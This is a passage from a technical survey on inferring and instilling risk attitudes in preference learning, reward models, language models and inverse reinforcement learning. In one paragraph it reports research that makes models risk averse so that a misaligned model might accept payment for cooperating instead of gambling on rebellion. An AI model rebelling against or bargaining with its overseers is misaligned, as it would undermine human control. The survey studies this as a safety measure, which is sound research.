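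| Lotteries that combine gains and losses | Loss aversion, once the reward weights and reference point are known |
| Repeated questions and dominated options | Choice noise and lapses |

Most of the records can be sure comparisons, because a reward model may have thousands of weights while prospect theory adds only five parameters. One lottery comparison for every nine sure ones seems a reasonable start. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons from 40 people, each person would then answer 25 lottery questions, enough for a rough estimate of how cautious they are but probably not for all five parameters. The developer can estimate the probability weighting from everyone's answers together and let only overall caution vary between people. The lotteries should use outcomes that also appear in the sure comparisons, so that both kinds of record help estimate the same rewards.

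If sure and risky comparisons imply different values for the same outcome, as they did for the traveller's flight B, having nine sure comparisons for every risky one will pull a joint fit towards the value that is wrong for gambles. To check, the developer can fit the risky records alone and see whether the values change. If they do, the model should use the sure comparisons only to rank outcomes and use the lotteries to estimate how far apart their values are. The developer should also keep some lottery records out of training for testing, since a model can predict sure comparisons very well and still be wrong about risk.

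### A simulated test with a mobile robot

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested joint training on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. At each decision the robot can go forward, slow down, stop, turn left, turn right, or go forward-left or forward-right. The pedestrians follow a standard model of how people in crowds steer around one another. For every scene and action, the researchers ran 50 simulations with different pedestrian behaviour, and the 50 results form the lottery for that action.

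Five features describe each result. The true reward gives them these weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance to a pedestrian | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. One user was risk neutral and ranked actions by expected reward. The other two followed prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and one with stronger loss aversion (λ = 3 instead of 2.25) and more distorted probabilities. The researchers trained two learners on each user's choices. The expected-utility learner assumes that V is the expected weighted sum of features. The prospect-theory learner estimates the reward weights and the risk parameters together.

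The learners were tested in scenes they had not seen and compared by regret, which is how much worse a learner's chosen action is than the user's choice, by the user's own valuation. With the risk-neutral user, the expected-utility learner had the lower regret. With both prospect-theory users, the prospect-theory learner did substantially better. Its regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

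A small calculation shows why more data doesn't rescue the expected-utility learner. Suppose a collision is a loss of 10 for the user with the median parameters. We ask her what sure loss would be as bad as some chance of a collision, with no loss otherwise. An expected-utility learner divides her answer by the probability to infer how bad a collision is:

| Chance of collision | Equally bad sure loss | Inferred loss from a collision |
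|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.54 | 27 |
| 10% | 1.33 | 13 |
| 50% | 4.14 | 8 |

No single loss value fits all three answers, so the learner settles on a compromise that depends on which probabilities are common in the training scenes. If most scenes involve a 2% risk, the learner will set the loss near 27, and the robot will then go to far too much trouble to avoid a 50% risk.

The prospect-theory learner can represent a risk-neutral user exactly by setting all five risk parameters to 1. But with limited data it also uses those parameters to fit random errors in her answers, which makes its choices worse. This disadvantage should shrink with more data, whereas the error from assuming a wrong model of the user remains.

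No human subjects took part, and Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary. The simulated risk-sensitive users followed exactly the family of formulas that the better learner assumed, which real people won't do. A simulated user can also weigh 50 results perfectly, while a person would need a short summary of them. Fifty simulations can also miss very rare events. A collision with a 1% chance doesn't appear in any of them about 60% of the time. Regret measures only the quality of the chosen actions, so a low figure doesn't prove that the learner separated the reward weights from the risk parameters correctly. By this measure, a robot also succeeds when it shares the user's distorted probabilities, which a designer may not want.

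### Training with a risk level chosen in advance

Other methods make an agent cautious without learning how cautious people are. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm for risk-aware preference-based reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent tries two policies and receives a preference between the two resulting trajectories. It updates its estimates of the reward and of how the environment behaves, discards policies that can no longer be the best, and picks the two remaining policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.

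The algorithm looks for the policy with the best conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the designer chooses α. The preferences compare trajectories that have already happened, so they give information about reward but not about how much of the average a person would give up to improve the worst case. A dataset with lottery comparisons could be used to estimate α, if conditional value at risk describes the person well.

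The designer must also choose when to apply the risk measure. The static version applies it once, to the total reward. The nested version applies it at every step and is more cautious. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of two steps, and α is one half. The worst half of the totals averages 0.5, so the static value is 0.5. The nested version counts only the 0 at each step, so its value is 0.

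For both versions, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound for the static version is proportional to 1/α, which makes it eight times as large at α = 0.05 as at 0.40. They tested the algorithm in an environment with four states and on a simulated running cheetah, using preferences that a program generated from total reward. The algorithm's regret in bad scenarios was significantly lower than that of competing algorithms.

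*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model that takes the risk level as an input, instead of training a separate model for each level. This makes it easier to serve users with different risk attitudes, but someone still has to find out which level suits each user.

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz propose testing directly whether an agent is risk-aligned, meaning that it acts in accordance with its user's risk preference. They designed experiments in gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares, and used them to test a well-known agent that learns from human preferences. They found shortcomings in both the preference data and the learning algorithm, which does not represent risk explicitly. In a test of this kind, researchers could use a gridworld with a short route past a hazard and a longer safe one, and train one agent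 on a cautious user's answers and another on a risk-neutral user's. If the users would take different routes but both agents take the same one, at least one agent is not risk-aligned.

### KTO and the shape of prospect theory

A popular method for training language models takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, which can give the impression that it learns people's attitudes to risk. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues train a model on single responses that people have labelled good or bad. The training objective assigns each response a value:

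λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

Here σ is the logistic function, and r measures how much more probable the response has become than it was under the original model. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the average of r over the model's own responses. As in prospect theory, the curve is steepest near the reference point and flattens on both sides. Once a good response has become much more probable, making it even more probable adds little value.

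The gains and losses in this formula are changes in the model's probabilities, not outcomes for a person. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people don't see the full distribution of a model's responses. The developer sets the risk parameter β and the loss-aversion parameters λ_D and λ_U by hand. Both λs default to 1, which means no loss aversion. The recommended settings for most benchmarks give good responses somewhat more total weight than bad ones.

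For models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In one comparison, KTO raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. These results are good evidence that the curve is useful for training, but they aren't evidence about anyone's risk attitude, because nobody chose between lotteries.

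### Predicting people's risky choices

A language model can learn to predict what people will choose without learning to choose in a particular way, and vice versa. A model might correctly predict that a user will refuse a gamble but still accept it on her behalf. Another might refuse the gamble because its developers made it cautious, even if it can't tell a cautious user from a bold one.

The main dataset for prediction is choices13k, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people, lists 14,568 questions from choices13k and 14,711 American participants, with an average of 17 responses per question. In one question, participants choose between a lottery with a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, and a lottery with a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23.

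The dataset is a limited guide to how a system should treat risk. The instructions for that question tell participants to maximise the dollars they receive. They get 10% of the result as a bonus, or no bonus if the result is negative. The answers therefore reflect small stakes and losses that nobody had to pay, and Holt and Laury's experiments suggest that people would be more cautious with larger sums.

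In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the percentage of people who chose each option. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the human percentages, fine-tuning only on the tokens containing those percentages, and reinforcement learning that rewards predictions close to them. On 1,462 held-out problems, the mean squared errors were 0.0144, 0.0155 and 0.0148 respectively, or typical errors of about 12 percentage points. The differences between the three methods were not significant. Peterson's best neural network had an error of 0.0113, and a neural version of prospect theory had 0.0204. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a percentage based on 17 people can easily be off by ten points.

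An advantage of reinforcement learning was that the model wrote out its reasoning, in which it mostly compared expected values and allowed for risk aversion. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with choices that always maximised expected value, the reasoning shifted towards calculating expected values. But with a weaker model of 2 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did significantly worse than fine-tuning.

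Predicting lottery choices doesn't always require a large model. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched for short formulas that fit choices13k. One of them, a form of prospect theory, was 82.4% accurate, compared with 82.33% for the neural version. This result is encouraging for joint training, which relies on a similar formula.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well two kinds of language model predict people's choices: base models, which have only learned to predict text, and aligned versions, which developers had trained further on human approval. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. For lotteries, the aligned model predicted better in 62 of 90.

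The lotteries came from *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, for which Marantz and Plonsky (2025) collected choices between gambles described in words. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment moves predictions towards how people ought to choose, which helps when people do choose that way. That is plausible for simple lotteries but less so for choices like those Allais described. The win counts don't show how large the differences were, and all the models were open-weight.

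All of these lottery tests concern the share of people who choose an option. A model could predict a 70% share perfectly and still be unable to predict whether its own user is in that 70%.

### Giving a model a risk attitude

A language model that makes decisions for someone already has its own risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments and found that all were risk averse, but to different degrees. Two users who give identical instructions to different models could therefore get different portfolios.

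Developers can change this attitude by training on lottery choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), Wang, Li and Chen generated pairs of lotteries and labeled the preferred option in each pair using a target utility function with logistic noise. They trained six models to follow each of six targets, including prospect theory and both cautious and risk-seeking utility functions. After DPO, the models agreed with the target's choices on 85–98% of new pairs. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help. The training mostly changed the models' attitudes to financial risk and had much smaller effects on their attitudes to ethical, social and health risks.

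Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tried to match a model's risk attitude to a described person. They had a model classify 400 personas, invented by a language model, as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For each persona, they paired a statement that fitted the label, such as a liking for risky bets, with one that did not, and trained two models on these pairs with DPO. The pairs contain no lotteries and, because the personas are invented, no judgments by the people described. They may also contain stereotypes, since one model labelled 94.5% of the women but only 24.5% of the men risk-averse in the classification task.

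The researchers then had the models answer lottery questions as new personas and fitted prospect theory to the answers. Training generally moved the parameters in the intended direction, but not always far enough. For personas who were cautious about both gains and losses, one model's loss-aversion parameter rose from 0.32 to 0.55. A value below 1 still means that losses count for less than equal gains, which is the opposite of loss aversion. The exponent for gains barely changed. In the later conference version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) claim an improvement only for the loss-related parameters.

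Developers sometimes want a model to have a risk attitude that no user has. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk averse about their own resources, so that a misaligned model might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Under the target attitude, an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth about 38 dollars. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if that description were always in its prompt. When they changed the format of the test, two of the four models trained this way made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for the same models trained on lottery answers. For the other two models, training on lottery answers worked as well or better.

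A developer who wants a model to act for a real user could fit a utility function to the user's lottery choices and use it to label the thousands of pairs that DPO needs. Wang and colleagues intend their target function to come from a survey of the user, although their experiments use standard parameter values. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) cautions that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict what it does as an agent, so the developer would need to test the trained model on actual tasks as well as on more lotteries.

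## Inferring a risk attitude from demonstrations when the reward is known

Suppose a person takes 50 euros for sure when she could have had an even chance of 150 euros or nothing. Under power utility, 50ᵃ must be at least half of 150ᵃ, so her exponent a is below about 0.63. Later she chooses the gamble when the chance of winning is 70%. This means 0.7 × 150ᵃ must be at least 50ᵃ, so a is above about 0.32. Each choice gives an inequality, and the utility functions that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set.

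We can infer less from the choices if we don't assume power utility. With u(0) = 0 and u(150) = 1, we learn only that u(50) is between 0.5 and 0.7, and any rising utility curve that meets these conditions is consistent with the choices.

These two choices are demonstrations with a single step, so they are ordinary lottery choices. Longer demonstrations are harder to interpret because each action affects which gambles come later. The simplest case is when the learner already knows the reward for each step, for example because it is money. Even then, the utility function it learns combines strength of preference with attitude to risk.

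### Why past earnings matter

Suppose the person can reach the choice between 50 euros for sure and a gamble on 150 euros or nothing by two routes, one that pays her nothing along the way and one that pays her 1,000 euros. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect most people to take the sure 50 euros if they have earned nothing so far and the gamble if they have already earned 1,000.

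Square-root utility predicts this if the gamble has an even chance of winning, because its risk premium shrinks as the amounts grow. She switches to the gamble once she has earned more than 6.25 euros. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods can't represent this behaviour, because they assume that her action depends only on the current state, which is the same on both routes.

Lazzati and Metelli's model assumes that the person maximises the expected utility of her total reward over H steps:

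E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

U must be continuous and strictly increasing, with fixed values at zero and at the largest possible total. To find the best policy for a given U, we add the running total y to the state and work backwards from the last step:

V_H(s, y) = maxₐ U(y + r(s, a))

V_h(s, y) = maxₐ E[V_{h+1}(s′, y + r(s, a))]

Here V is the best expected utility she can still achieve. The running total is all she needs to remember about the past. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a multiple of some small amount.

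Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step task in which the best policy that ignores the running total falls 0.5 short of the optimum, on a utility scale from 0 to 4. Past earnings make no difference if U is linear or exponential. In the exponential case, this is because earlier earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) notes that, among risk measures based on utility, only the exponential family (which includes risk neutrality as a limiting case) allows this kind of consistent step-by-step planning.

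If the environment involves no chance, the person picks the sequence with the highest total reward whatever her utility function, so her behaviour gives no evidence about her attitude to risk.

### What one environment leaves open

A policy determines how likely each total reward G is. If η_E(G) is the probability of G under the person's policy and η_π(G) its probability under some other policy π, then U is feasible exactly when

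Σ η_E(G) U(G) ≥ Σ η_π(G) U(G) for every policy π

The feasible set contains every U under which no other policy is better than hers. Lazzati and Metelli show that we can check this one decision at a time. U is feasible if, at every state, step and running total of reward that she reaches, her action is at least as good as any alternative.

They then ask whether any member of this set could be used in place of the person's true utility function to predict what she will do elsewhere, imitate her, or judge how good some other policy is for her. For each of these uses, demonstrations from one environment may not be enough.

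For prediction, suppose she chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives 0, 25, 75 or 100 euros with equal probability, and action 2 gives 25 or 75 euros with equal probability. She chooses action 1. In a new environment, action 2 instead gives a 30% chance of 100 euros and otherwise nothing. Here are two feasible utility functions, rescaled so that 100 euros has a utility of 1:

| | First function | Second function |
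|---|---|---|
| Utility of 25 euros | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Utility of 75 euros | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Action 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Action 2, original environment | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Action 2, new environment | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both functions explain her original choice, but the first predicts that she will switch to action 2 and the second predicts that she won't. Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example in which the rewards change and the probabilities stay the same.

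Suppose a program is learning to imitate her, and she takes 50 euros for sure over a 9% chance of 100 euros. Her utility for 50 euros could be 0.09, which makes the two options equally good, or it could be 0.999. If the program settles on 0.09, it might take the gamble on her behalf. If the true value is 0.999, that would lose her about nine tenths of the utility she could have had.

Inferring how the demonstrator values other policies fails even more easily. If she chooses 200 euros when she could also have had 100 euros or nothing, her utility for 100 euros could be almost anywhere between her utilities for nothing and for 200 euros.

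These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. Some of their utility functions are also very strange. If we assume power utility in the prediction example, her original choice implies an exponent of at least 1, and anyone with an exponent between 1 and about 5.6 would stay with action 1 in the new environment. Assuming a family of curves makes prediction possible here, but the prediction is reliable only if the assumption is right.

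### Using several environments

A utility function that explains the person's behaviour in several environments must belong to the feasible set of each one, so a new environment can rule out candidates but never add them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that optimal behaviour across all possible environments determines U completely, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps.

The proof rebuilds the standard gamble out of whole sequences of actions. The learner varies q, the probability of the better total, until the sure action and the risky one are both optimal. A single gamble can't span the whole range of totals, because its two outcomes share the reward for the first step. The proof therefore links three gambles. If each step pays at most 1 and the largest total has a utility of 1, the three indifference points give

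U(1.5) = q₁ + (1 − q₁)U(1)

U(1) = q₂U(1.5) + (1 − q₂)U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃U(1)

These are three equations with three unknowns. In a two-step task, indifference points of 0.54, 0.57 and 0.71 give U(1) = 0.71, which matches square-root utility. Once U(1) is known, one more gamble is enough to find the utility of any other total.

Nobody can observe a person in every environment, and the proof also requires her to reveal when she is indifferent. A more practical approach is to choose the environments carefully. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the learner design an environment, observe the person's best policy in it, and use the result to design the next. They describe her attitude with a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of outcomes that gives worse ones more weight. Their method assumes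 her true attitude is on a finite list of candidates, so the learner only has to tell the candidates apart.

One environment can be enough if it is rich and the learner sees the whole policy. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), Cao, Wu and Xu study a client who continuously decides how much to invest and consume. They give conditions under which her complete policy determines her utility functions and how she discounts the future. The utility functions apply to the reward at each stage, not to the total. A real record of her decisions covers only the situations she has met, which is much less than a complete policy.

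### Testing a candidate and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli give two algorithms that work with limited data. Both require demonstrations from one or more environments and the ability to sample what each action does in those environments.

The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests whether a candidate U is compatible with the demonstrations:

1. Estimate how often the person's policy leads to each total reward, and calculate her expected utility under U.
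2. Estimate the environment's probabilities from the samples, and calculate the best achievable expected utility by working backwards as above.
3. Subtract the first number from the second, and add up these gaps over all the environments.
4. Accept U if the sum is below a chosen threshold.

In the opening example, the person took 50 euros over an even chance of 150. Under linear utility, the best option is worth 75 and hers is worth 50, so the gap is 25. Under square-root utility, her choice is best and the gap is zero. A threshold above zero allows for small mistakes, but it also accepts utility functions that explain her behaviour less well.

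With enough data, the algorithm is very likely to classify every candidate correctly except those whose gap is within ε of the threshold. For a single candidate, the number of demonstrations needed per environment grows roughly with N²H²/ε², where N is the number of environments. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states, although the number of samples needed from the environment does. Guaranteeing the result for many candidates at once takes more demonstrations, and halving ε then multiplies the number needed by about 16 instead of four.

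The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a compatible utility function. It starts with a guess and finds the best policy for it. It then lowers the utility of totals that this policy reaches more often than the person does, and raises the utility of totals she reaches more often:

U ← projection of [U − α Σᵢ (ηᵢ* − η_E,ᵢ)]

Here ηᵢ* is the distribution of totals under the best policy for the current U in environment i, η_E,ᵢ is the person's distribution, and α is the step size. The projection replaces the result with the nearest function that never decreases, isn't too steep and has the required values at both ends.

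Suppose the algorithm starts the opening example with linear utility, so that 0, 50 and 150 euros have utilities of 0, 0.33 and 1. The best policy takes the gamble and gets 0 euros half the time and 150 the other half, while the person always gets 50. With α = 0.2, the step changes the utilities to −0.1, 0.53 and 0.9, and the projection restores the ends to 0 and 1. The sure 50 euros now has a higher utility than the gamble, which is worth 0.5, so the best policy takes the 50 euros too, the gap is zero and the utilities stop changing. With α = 0.5, the utility of 50 euros would have been 0.83. Both values are consistent with the person's choice, and the data don't favour either.

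The algorithm returns the average of all the functions it has tried. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough steps and data, this average is very likely to have a total gap of at most ε. The guarantee covers how well the average explains the demonstrations, but not how close it is to the person's true utility function.

### Fifteen people and a five-step task

To test the model on people, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would act in a task with five steps and four levels. Everyone starts at the second level. At each step there are three actions:

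| Action | Pay at levels 1 to 4 (euros) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0, 30, 100, 500 | Same level |
| Climb | 0, 0, 0, 0 | One-third chance of going up a level |
| Grab | 0, 60, 200, 1,000 | One-fifth chance of dropping a level |

At the top level, climbing has no effect, and at the bottom level, grabbing carries no risk of a drop. The participants knew all the rewards and probabilities. They said which action they would take in 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far, and the researchers filled in the remaining combinations from the nearest answers.

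Ten of the 15 people gave answers that depended on what they had already earned. That is good evidence against models that ignore past earnings, but weaker evidence for this model. People who were unsure might have answered similar questions differently by accident, and listing past earnings may have prompted people to consider them. The choices were also hypothetical, and the group was small and had the background to understand the task.

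Lazzati and Metelli then measured how well four utility functions explained each person's policy. They divided the gap by the best achievable expected utility, so that 0% is a perfect fit:

| Utility function | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Square root | 13% |
| Fitted to the person's own standard gambles | 22% |
| Linear | 28% |
| Squared | 45% |

For two participants, the gap was at most 1% under all four functions. Their behaviour fit clear risk aversion, risk neutrality and clear risk seeking almost equally well, so five steps of a fairly rich task revealed practically nothing about their attitude to risk.

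The measure favours the square root, which may be why the averages seem to show that most people were risk averse. If someone gets a sure total 25% below the best available one, the gap is 25% under linear utility, 13% under the square root and 44% under the square, even though no risk is involved. Two participants had gaps of 25%, 11% and 44%, which almost exactly match this pattern. A fairer comparison would count how many of each person's actions each function predicts.

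The same caveat applies to the standard gambles. Each participant had answered eight of them, comparing sure amounts of 10 to 2,000 euros with a chance of winning 5,000. On average, the resulting utility functions explained the five-step behaviour less well than a single square-root function used for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their utilities from single decisions to a sequence of five, and that the square root may happen to suit this simple task. Wakker and Deneffe also found that standard gambles tend to exaggerate risk aversion. For one participant, though, the standard gambles did far better, with a gap of 2% compared with 25% for the square root.

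Lazzati and Metelli ran the search algorithm on that participant's policy from three starting functions. The resulting curves had similar shapes but different positions, as expected if the feasible set is large. The best step size was 100, compared with 1 in simulations with several environments, which they attribute to the smaller feasible set there.

### Imitating without a utility function

A program that only has to act as the person would in the same environment may not need her utility function. In a follow-up paper, *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for a policy that reaches each total reward about as often as she does. This copies the effects of her risk attitude without explaining them. They prove that a policy based on the state, the step and the reward collected so far can match her distribution of total rewards exactly, even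 if her own policy depends on the past in a more complicated way.

Their simpler method counts how often the demonstrator took each action at each state, step and rounded running total of reward, and copies those frequencies. They tested it on 50 randomly generated five-step environments, each with two states and two actions. They measured error as the average distance between matching quantiles of the demonstrator's and the learned policy's distributions of total reward, which ranges from 0 to 5. With 10,000 demonstrations, the method's error was 0.005. Two standard methods that ignore past rewards had errors of 0.068, hardly lower than with 300 demonstrations. When the simulated demonstrator also ignored past rewards, ordinary copying was slightly more accurate than their method.

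Counting works badly in large environments because most situations rarely come up. With 300 states, the error was still 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations. If the environment's probabilities are known, the program can instead estimate the person's distribution of totals and calculate a policy that produces a similar distribution. The estimate had an error of 0.008 in the large environment, and the policy's error can be at most about twice that. These tests used no human data. Copying the distribution also doesn't determine what the program should do when the environment changes.

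### Risk as a reaction to surprises

An earlier method places the attitude to risk in a different part of the model. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent compares what happened with what it expected:

surprise = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

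Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value by a fraction of the surprise. Ratliff and Mazumdar first pass the surprise through a value function v like the one in prospect theory, with sensitivity k₊ and exponent ζ₊ for good surprises, and k₋ and ζ₋ for bad ones. An agent that reacts more strongly to bad surprises learns lower estimates for risky actions.

Suppose both exponents are 1 and bad surprises count k times as much as good ones. The value Q of an even chance of 150 euros or nothing settles where the two kinds of surprise balance:

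0.5 × (150 − Q) = 0.5 × k × Q

If k is 2, Q is 50, so a person who chooses 50 euros over this gamble has a k of at least 2. If she accepts the gamble at a 70% chance, her k is at most about 4.7. The same choices that put bounds on the exponent of a utility function at the start of this section therefore also put bounds on loss aversion.

The learner assumes that the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, and searches for the parameters that make her recorded actions most probable. Each step of the search requires the value of every action and the derivative of that value with respect to each parameter. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that repeated updating converges to these values and derivatives. Their proof needs a slightly altered value function, because the usual one can be infinitely steep at the reference point.

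The guarantee doesn't extend to the search as a whole, because the likelihood can have several peaks. The researchers therefore start from five random points in their main tests and keep the best result. Only the ratio of k₊ to k₋ can be recovered from behaviour when the reference point is zero, as in their tests, because doubling both leaves the balance between good and bad surprises unchanged.

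The method was tested on a grid world where one kind of final square gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −1. The agent moves in the intended direction 93% of the time. The demonstrations were 1,000 trajectories from each of five simulated agents, whose behaviour ranged from risk seeking to strongly loss averse. With the altered value function, the average total variation distance between the learned and true action probabilities was only 0.010 to 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1.

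In another test, the simulated agent followed prospect theory, but the learner assumed an exponential value function, which can't be both risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. The average error rose from 0.015 to 0.054, yet the learner still predicted the agent's most likely path correctly. Predicting the most likely path is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right risk attitude.

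The ride-sharing test used real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. At each moment a passenger chooses whether to take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one, while her satisfaction with the trip declines. The more loss averse she is, the more likely she is to ride immediately. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, with average errors of about 0.01 or less. But the passengers were simulated, so the test shows that the method can handle realistic prices, not that real passengers behave this way.

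Ratliff and Mazumdar's model allows for random errors in a person's choices, while Lazzati and Metelli's treats errors only as a gap below the optimum. The weakness of Ratliff and Mazumdar's model is that choices depend only on the current state. Someone choosing between the sure 50 euros and the gamble would have the same probability of taking each whether she had already earned nothing or 1,000 euros. Ten of the 15 people in the later study did not behave this way. When the reward is known, one could add the running total to the state, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that this can make the state space enormous, and that a model of behaviour designed for the original states may not be realistic for the new ones.

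## Inferring reward and risk attitude together from demonstrations

A learner can look up a wage or a fare, but not how much a driver dislikes being close to the car ahead. It has to infer both her reward and her attitude to risk from her driving, and a change in one can offset the effect of a change in the other.

Suppose a person takes 40 dollars for sure over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. She may value money in proportion to its amount and be risk averse, or she may be risk neutral and value 40 dollars more than half as much as 100 dollars. More one-step choices can't distinguish these explanations if her risk attitude is a curve applied to the reward r(x) of each outcome x. As with a flexible reward model, the choices reveal only the combined curve, and a combined curve of √x could come entirely from her risk attitude or entirely from her reward.

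### Assuming that rewards add up

Now offer her two routes, each with two steps and no element of chance. One pays 40 dollars at each step. The other pays nothing at the first step and 100 dollars at the second. Suppose she takes the 100. If the value of a route is the sum of the values of its steps, then

r(100) > 2r(40)

so 40 dollars is worth less than half as much to her as 100. A risk-neutral person with those values would have taken the gamble. She turned it down, so she must be risk averse.

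The 100 dollars has to come last. If it came at the first step, a risk-neutral person who gave the second step half weight could value 40 dollars 0.6 times as much as 100 dollars and still make both choices. Two payments of 40 dollars would be worth 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 times as much to her as the 100 dollars. When the 100 dollars comes last, discounting lowers its value relative to the two payments, so choosing it still shows that 40 dollars is worth less than half as much to her.

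Adding up the values of separate payments works especially badly for money. Two payments of 40 dollars leave her with 80, and everyone prefers 100 to 80, including a risk-neutral person who values each extra dollar less than the last. If she is risk neutral and values a total at its square root, 40 dollars for sure is worth 6.3 and the gamble 5, so she takes the 40 dollars. Two payments of 40 are worth 8.9 and 100 dollars is worth 10, so she takes the 100. A learner that adds up the value of each payment would wrongly infer that she is risk averse. More choices between sure sums couldn't correct the mistake, because they would show only that she prefers more money.

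Adding up the values of separate steps is more plausible when each step is over before the next begins, as with a minute of noise or a stretch of rough road. It fails when one outcome changes the value of another. For example, a return ticket is worth more to someone who has the outbound ticket. With three or more steps, a learner can detect this failure by checking whether a person's trade-offs between two steps stay the same regardless of what happens at the others. This check can't detect the problem with money, because a person's trade-offs between two sure payments don't depend on what she already has.

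Even when rewards do add up, we can't fully determine them from behaviour in a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that if people maximise expected reward with some noise, any amount of such behaviour determines their reward only up to potential shaping. Modelling the person with a coherent risk measure doesn't remove this ambiguity, because shaping changes the total reward on every complete path from a given start by the same amount and so leaves their choices unchanged.

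*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from demonstrations in several environments carries over to new ones if the original environments' transition matrices (the probabilities of moving between states) are linearly independent. This holds even when the learner hasn't fully identified the reward. The proof covers only the reward, so it guarantees nothing about a risk attitude learned alongside it.

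### Cutting down the risk envelope

Singh and colleagues model a cautious person by her risk envelope, which her actions can reveal. Suppose first that the learner knows the costs. A driver chooses how much room u to leave, on a scale from 0 to 10. Her cost is (10 − u)² if the car ahead brakes and u² if it doesn't. A driver who put the chance of braking at q and minimised expected cost would leave u = 10q.

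The driver leaves 3, so her cost is 49 with braking and 9 without. The learner calculates that 3 is the best choice when the probability of braking is 0.3. At that probability, her expected cost is 0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9 = 21. If her envelope also contained a probability of 0.4, her worst expected cost would be at least 25, and she could have lowered it by leaving more room. Her envelope therefore contains no probability above 0.3.

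This action gives no information about the lower end of the envelope, because only the highest probability of braking matters while braking is the costlier event. So the learner needs a situation where braking is the better outcome. Suppose she will lose sight of the car ahead unless it brakes, which adds 100 to the cost of no braking. If she now leaves 1, the same reasoning shows that her envelope contains no probability below 0.1. No single estimate of q could explain both actions, because the extra 100 doesn't depend on how much room she leaves, so a driver with one estimate would have left the same room both times.

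With more than two possible events, the learner starts with all the distributions over them and makes one cut for each demonstration:

g · v ≤ τ′

Here v is a distribution, g lists the cost of the person's action under each event, and τ′ is the highest expected cost among the distributions that could make her action the best. A linear program finds τ′. If she makes no mistakes, what remains after the cut always contains her true envelope.

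Even with unlimited data, the remaining set can be larger than her true envelope, because some distributions may never affect what she does. Singh and colleagues prove that the predictions still become exact if the demonstrations cover the situations of interest and each cost is a strictly convex function of the action, as in the example. In a simulation with five control variables and three events, the prediction error fell sharply within ten demonstrations, and about twenty were enough to approximate the envelope closely. One wrong action could permanently remove part of the true envelope, a weakness this method shares with polyhedral questionnaires.

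### When the costs are unknown too

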